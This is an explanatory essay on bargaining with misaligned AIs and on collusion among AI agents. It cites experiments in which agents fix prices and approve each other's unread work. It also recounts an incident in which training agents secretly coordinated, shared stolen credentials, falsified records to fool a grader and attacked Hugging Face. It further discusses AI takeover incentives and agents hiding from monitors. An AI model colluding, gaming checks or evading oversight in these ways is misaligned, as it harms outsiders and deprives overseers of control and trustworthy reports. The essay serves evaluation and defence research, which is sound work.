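An AI has good reasons to doubt a developer's promises. Developers control nearly everything it sees, and they often test models in invented situations. They have an incentive to offer fake deals, because an AI that accepts one reveals its misalignment and gets nothing in return. They can also erase its memory and negotiate again using what they learned the first time. Stastny and colleagues accept that negotiating is riskier for the AI than for people, and suggest that companies promise to compensate it for what it reveals.

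Finnveden finds it encouraging that an AI is probably not very dangerous if developers can make it believe anything, and that one able to distinguish real evidence from fakes may also be able to recognise a real offer. A commenter on his notes replies that teaching a hostile AI more about its situation, so that it can trust an offer, may also make it better at taking over.

Companies could become more believable by keeping small promises first. Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that developers adopt honesty policies, according to Transformer. Developers would attach a marker to genuine offers and never use it in a fictional test. If they deceived a model for safety reasons, they would compensate it. Such a policy would restrict some tests, because many depend on convincing a model that an invented situation is real.

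Even an honest company may be unable to keep its promises to an AI. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that no company has the authority to promise a share of humanity's future resources. The people who will control those resources may not exist yet, and people alive today may not agree to share them. The paper therefore suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon, without long-term promises from people. For example, a developer could give a model computing time as soon as it demonstrates a hidden ability.

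The chance to make a useful deal might also be brief. The taxonomy describes a case where developers can control one model well enough not to need a deal, but its successor is already too powerful to accept anything they can offer. Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. Transformer warns that if a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme to sell the evidence.

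It is also unclear whom an agreement would bind, because a deal made with one copy of a model may have no effect on another copy that has no information about it. Stastny and colleagues suggest adding a summary of the deal to later prompts or training the model on documents about it. Developers would then have to check that the other copies behaved differently.

### Whether the AI would keep its word

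Yudkowsky and Soares consider a more ambitious deal, in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence and it promises in return to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future people would want. They argue that people should refuse, because the AI would not keep the promise once it had grown.

Yudkowsky and Soares base part of their argument on why people keep promises. A good reputation is useful to anyone who will need partners again, but its benefits come much later. Evolution could not easily produce people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced people with a general dislike of lying and cheating. This is why people sometimes keep their word even when nobody will know. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training, which works differently, would produce the same general dislike, so an AI could learn to protect its reputation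 without acquiring any sense of honour.

They add that human honour has often failed when one side was much stronger, as with the broken treaties with Native Americans and the many people who rose to power and then betrayed their supporters. They also acknowledge that some rulers rewarded even foreign supporters generously.

The rest of the argument is that a superintelligence would have no incentive to keep its promise. It could break the promise without fear of punishment. Two AI systems that could read each other's code might make agreements that held, as the proof-searching programs do, but people can't read an AI well enough to predict what it will decide after it has become far more intelligent. It therefore gains nothing by being an AI that keeps promises, because people would treat it the same way if it were only pretending.

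Yudkowsky and Soares compare people deciding whether to trust an AI to someone buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. A seller's assurances don't raise that chance, since the owner of a broken car would give them too. Badly needing a car doesn't raise it either. Likewise, a company's fear of a reckless competitor would give it no better grounds for trusting its own AI.

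One reply is that language models learn from human writing and may pick up human attitudes to promises from it. Finnveden suggests that an AI might consider it wrong to betray someone who had made it a sincere offer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals for such reasons, but expect the trait to disappear or change as the AI becomes much more capable. They compare this to an adult who doesn't feel bound by a promise made at age four. Nobody has been able to test that prediction. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the vending simulation, which suggests that present models can't be relied on to keep their word either, at least in a competitive game.

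Stastny and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having the AI help first and receive most of its payment later, so the main promise is the one that people make. Once the AI has revealed a security hole, it can't take the information back. People would have to trust the AI only about things they can't check yet, such as whether it has stopped sabotaging research. For those, they could delay payment until better tools let them examine the records.

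The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Stastny and colleagues also expect an AI with a good chance of taking over to ignore most offers. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should keep any promise they make to an AI. They object to users promising ChatGPT money for a better answer without intending to pay, even though they think ChatGPT is probably not conscious.

Delayed payment gives the AI a limited stake in people remaining in control. Suppose a risk-neutral AI has earned 5 percent of future resources and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that people will pay. It will break its word once its chance of taking over rises above 2.5 percent.

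## When AI agents cooperate against people's wishes

A deal that two agents keep is good for both of them, but not necessarily for anyone else. Cooperating takes the same abilities whether or not it harms other people. The Claude agents that ended their fight over a program had to work out what the others wanted, propose terms and trust one another to keep them. Sellers who agree to overcharge their customers have to do the same. A test that measures only how well agents get along would give both groups a high score.

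Collusion, as defined earlier, includes cooperation that harms outsiders or breaks people's instructions. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines it more narrowly, as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". The wider definition is more useful here because agents can raise prices together openly, and can break a safety rule together long before anyone is hurt.

### Agreeing on prices

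Anthropic tested agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. Three to eight agents played. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

Suppose three sellers pay 10 a unit and face 30 buyers, each of whom wants one unit and will pay up to 14. If all three charge 14, each serves ten buyers and earns 40. A seller that drops to 13.99 serves all 30 and earns 119.70. The others have to follow, and further undercutting pushes the price down to almost 10, where no seller earns much. The sellers are in a social dilemma, and holding the price at 14 counts as cooperation among them. But the buyers then pay 120 more in total than they would at a price of 10, and the sellers gain the same amount, so the agreement produces no overall gain.

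When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

Sellers can keep the price high without talking if they expect to keep meeting. Suppose the others would respond to any price cut by selling at cost from then on. A cut then earns about 120 once, while holding the price earns 40 every round. If the chance of another round is *s*, holding is worth 40/(1 − *s*), which is more than 120 when *s* is above 2/3. With eight sellers, each would earn only 15 a round, and *s* would have to be above 7/8. A public board helps sellers keep the price high because they can all see a cut and respond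 to it.

Competitors with the same costs would charge the same price even without colluding, just above 10 in the example, so identical prices don't prove collusion. How far the price stays above cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report that for the version without a channel. The explicit price floors are therefore the stronger evidence.

In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat to form cartels in a simulated market, although their instructions mentioned only profit. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites experiments in which much simpler learning programs kept prices above the competitive level even without communicating.

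These agents were told to make money and did so, so their collusion harmed the buyers but may have suited the sellers' owners. Telling a model that an action is unfair doesn't reliably stop it. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret tools for colluding in a bluffing game and a game about a shared resource. The agents accepted the tools whenever doing so gave them an advantage, even when the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others.

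### Approving work that nobody checked

Agents can also collude against the people they work for. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang had pairs of agents complete a series of ten tasks each and judge each other's work after every task. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner had done it. But the two could exchange only about 1,000 characters per task, and a log was typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. An agent that followed the rules therefore had to reject its partner's work every time.

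*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the agents stopped following the rule. The pair earned 10 points for each correct verdict, whether or not the agent had seen the log. In these runs, the partner's work was correct 87 percent of the time, so accepting it without seeing the log earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earned 1.3. An agent that obeyed the rule was repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong.

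According to Luo and colleagues, both agents accepted work without the log at least once in 93.6 percent of series in the original study, which covered ten models. They never did this on the first task. *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, adds that they did it in 66 percent of all rounds and that it became the settled practice in 79 percent of cases.

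The newspaper describes three ways the agents reached that result. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90 percent of trials. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually broke the rule first and the other followed after seeing it rewarded. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same conclusion without discussing it.

Only the first route involves an agreement, and the payoffs explain why the others work without one. Members of a cartel are always tempted to cheat, because each could earn more by undercutting the rest. Here neither agent has that temptation, since accepting earns it more whatever the partner does. The agents may not be cooperating by the strict definition, because neither gives anything up for the other. But the result for the operator is the same as if they had conspired, since two agents that were supposed to check each other have stopped doing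 so.

Luo and colleagues examined the private notes of 100 agents running the model Qwen3.6 and found that 98 had written a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. When an agent that was still rejecting such work wrote a note like this, it accepted the next time in 63.8 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent after other notes. This is a correlation, but the order of events fits the idea that the agents argued themselves out of the rule.

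One could reply that the rule was absurd, and that accepting a good summary was a sensible response to it. There is something to this, but the instructions told agents to maximise their reward while complying with the rule. The collusion also outlasted its excuse. Cahyono ran a shorter version with three models, saved 15 histories per model in which collusion had already formed, and restarted each of them under changed conditions. The figures are the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work:

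| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| **Rewards end, and the agents are told** | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| **Unexplained penalty for each violation** | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| **Same penalty, with a message naming the violation** | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| **Rewards end, and one agent loses its memory** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rewards end, and both agents lose their memory** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

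Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour and memory kept it going. In the row for one lost memory, the joint figure is zero because the fresh agent always rejected, but its experienced partner still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the rewards continued, the fresh agent usually learned to accept as well. With Gemini, collusion returned within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs that kept one experienced agent, and in only 4 of 15 where both were fresh.

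Cahyono then lifted the message limit so that agents could send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The experienced partners accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. So they had come to believe that a summary was enough evidence, rather than become loyal to each other, and they dropped the habit once complete logs were available. Cahyono selected only pairs that had colluded fairly quickly, so collusion may be less persistent in general.

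An operator who can't fix the underlying problem might try to punish the approval of faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty *λ* for accepting faulty work. If the work is right with probability *p*, accepting it unseen is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + *λ*), and rejecting it is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*. Rejecting is better only if

*λ* > (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

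The penalty must be above about 11 when *p* is 0.87 and above 36 when *p* is 0.95. The better the agents are at their tasks, the harder it is to make them check each other this way.

Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with a reward that depended on the evidence. Without the log, an agent got 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work was fine. With the log, it got 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Collusion fell from 65 percent of rounds to 1 percent, with no detectable loss in the quality of the agents' own work. The trained agents also resisted colluding with an untrained partner that accepted everything. This is a good result, but it comes from one model in one game where software could automatically check whether the log had arrived, and many real rules are harder to check.

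### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, intending each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reading the messages and about 1,300 agent transcripts with the help of AI.

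The agents began by asking one another for help. Soon they were sharing stolen credentials, tools, warnings and ways to cheat. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its recruits passed work on to others. The agents developed conventions for claiming shared equipment or telling others to stop, but they didn't always coordinate well and sometimes came into conflict.

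Their common aim was to fool the program they thought would grade them. They had worked out early on how to produce the required answers, but believed the grader would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. According to METR, no such check existed in OpenAI's set-up. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were trying to pass their tests, and neither describes a larger plan.

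Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the others. An experiment might require an agent to disable the program it had been told to break into, and if the experiment went wrong, the agent would almost certainly fail. Others crashed or ended their own runs while sending back information. Recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to volunteer, in one case with the words "please honor commit".

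The earlier accounts of cooperation explain only part of this. Many volunteers had little to lose, because their task was impossible or they believed the grader would disqualify them anyway. Suppose such an agent thinks it has a 2 percent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. On average, it gives up 0.02 of a pass and the others gain 3 passes in total. This is cooperation by the definition used for the prisoner's dilemma, and the others gain 150 times what the agent gives up. But an agent that cared only about its own result would not give up even the 2 percent, because nobody could repay it after its run had ended. Fear of retaliation can't explain the sacrifice either.

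METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the board's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". The possible explanations for that inclination are not equally well supported.

The best-supported explanation is that impossible tasks drove agents to look for help. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (22 percent) had not been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work longer. This explains why agents looked for help, but not why they then worked for others.

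OpenAI believes the second part comes from training. It trains models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they began doing the same through unapproved channels. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found agents leaving notes for strangers as early as May, including a request for a missing file. In one run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply as training went on. This fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody has trained the same model without the tool for comparison. METR did not investigate this.

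Agents may also have influenced one another by example. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon took part, and Anderson cites one that reasoned it should continue because of "peers doing it". But Anderson also notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so seeing others take part may have served more as a justification than as a motive.

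METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They found the summaries too charitable at times and could not rule out deliberate deception, which weakens METR's account. The approximate number of participants is fairly certain, but their motives are less so.

### Getting agents to report one another

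As of August, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. At least one agent refused to join after recognising the activity as malicious. Refusing keeps an agent out of the wrongdoing, but it doesn't prevent the group from continuing.

Competition authorities encourage members of human cartels to report the others, often by sparing the first to confess from punishment. This puts the members back in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting on the group helps everyone outside it. The same offer might work on self-interested AI agents if they believed it. It would do little against agents like those in the approval experiment, which had mostly persuaded themselves that they were doing nothing wrong.

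### Less conflict, more collusion

Anderson argues that developers face a trade-off. Training agents for teamwork reduces conflict but may leave them too ready to drop their own task for one that a group gives them. Subagent training is the most likely cause of this problem. It also rewards brief messages, which may be harder for people to read. Training agents to resist exploitation makes them harder to recruit but more prone to conflict and harder to correct.

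A small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose an action costs an agent 1, gives its fellow agents 2 and costs people outside the group *h*. The agent gives its fellows' payoff a weight of *w* and the outsiders' a weight of *v*. It acts if

2*w* > 1 + *vh*.

At a *w* of 0.4, the agent refuses to join a cartel, but it also refuses cooperation that harms nobody, where *h* is 0. At 0.6, it cooperates when nobody else is harmed. If cooperating harms outsiders by 1, it still cooperates unless *v* is above 0.2. At a *w* of 1, where the agent cares about the other agents as much as about itself, it cooperates despite that harm unless *v* is above 1.

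Raising *w* alone therefore increases both kinds of cooperation, and lowering it reduces both. In principle, developers could avoid this dilemma by raising *v* as well, but a team exercise in which no outsider can be hurt gives an agent no practice at weighing outsiders' interests. The weights also leave out obedience. The agents that approved unread work harmed nobody when the work was good, so concern for outsiders might not have stopped them. Luo and colleagues succeeded by rewarding agents for following the rule itself.

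Groups add another difficulty because a group can lack a property that all its members have, as the result on corrigible agents showed. Anderson adds that agents could also learn to work together to hide from a monitoring model.

### Telling wanted from unwanted cooperation

An evaluator has to start with the effect on people outside the group. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, measures how far a subgroup's coordination damages the objective that everyone was given. The measurement needs a baseline, such as the price that competing sellers would charge in the pricing game or the verdicts that rule-following agents would give in the approval experiment. *Colosseum* also requires evidence of a collusive action, because agents may discuss a plan that they never carry out. The silent price matching shows that agents may also coordinate without discussing a plan.

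If 87 percent of the work is sound, a pair of agents that approve everything unread will be right 87 percent of the time, and an operator who looks only at accuracy will think they are competent reviewers. An evaluator can tell the difference by planting faults in the work, as long as the evaluator also checks what the agents could have read. Reviewers without the full log should not approve anything, but among those that have it, an honest reviewer will reject the faulty work and one that has stopped checking will approve it.

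An evaluator can also check where an agent's current task came from. When people want the cooperation, the evaluator can usually trace the task to a person, through a channel that person set up. On the unsanctioned board, METR traced the work of 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents to a single coordinator that no human had appointed. An agent that abandons its own assignment at a stranger's request deserves a closer look even if the request is harmless.

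Secrecy is strong evidence that agents are working against people's wishes, but its absence proves little. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed an interest in altering their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. Yet the agents were trying to deceive the automated grader, and they often stated their intentions plainly in their reasoning. The pricing agents also acted openly, using a public board. An evaluator should therefore compare an agent's own account with records it can't edit, and should examine the whole group's records together. Anderson describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers split the work into harmless-looking pieces for separate Claude agents, so that no single agent's task revealed the plan.

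Changing the group or the task can show why agents break a rule. If an evaluator replaces one agent with a fresh one and the other keeps breaking the rule, as in Cahyono's experiment, the cause is partly what the remaining agent has learned, and removing its partner won't fix that. If the agents stop once they can do their job properly, the job was badly designed.

None of this helps unless people act on what they find. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run were using the repository as an improvised message board. This was eleven days before the board behind the attack appeared. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
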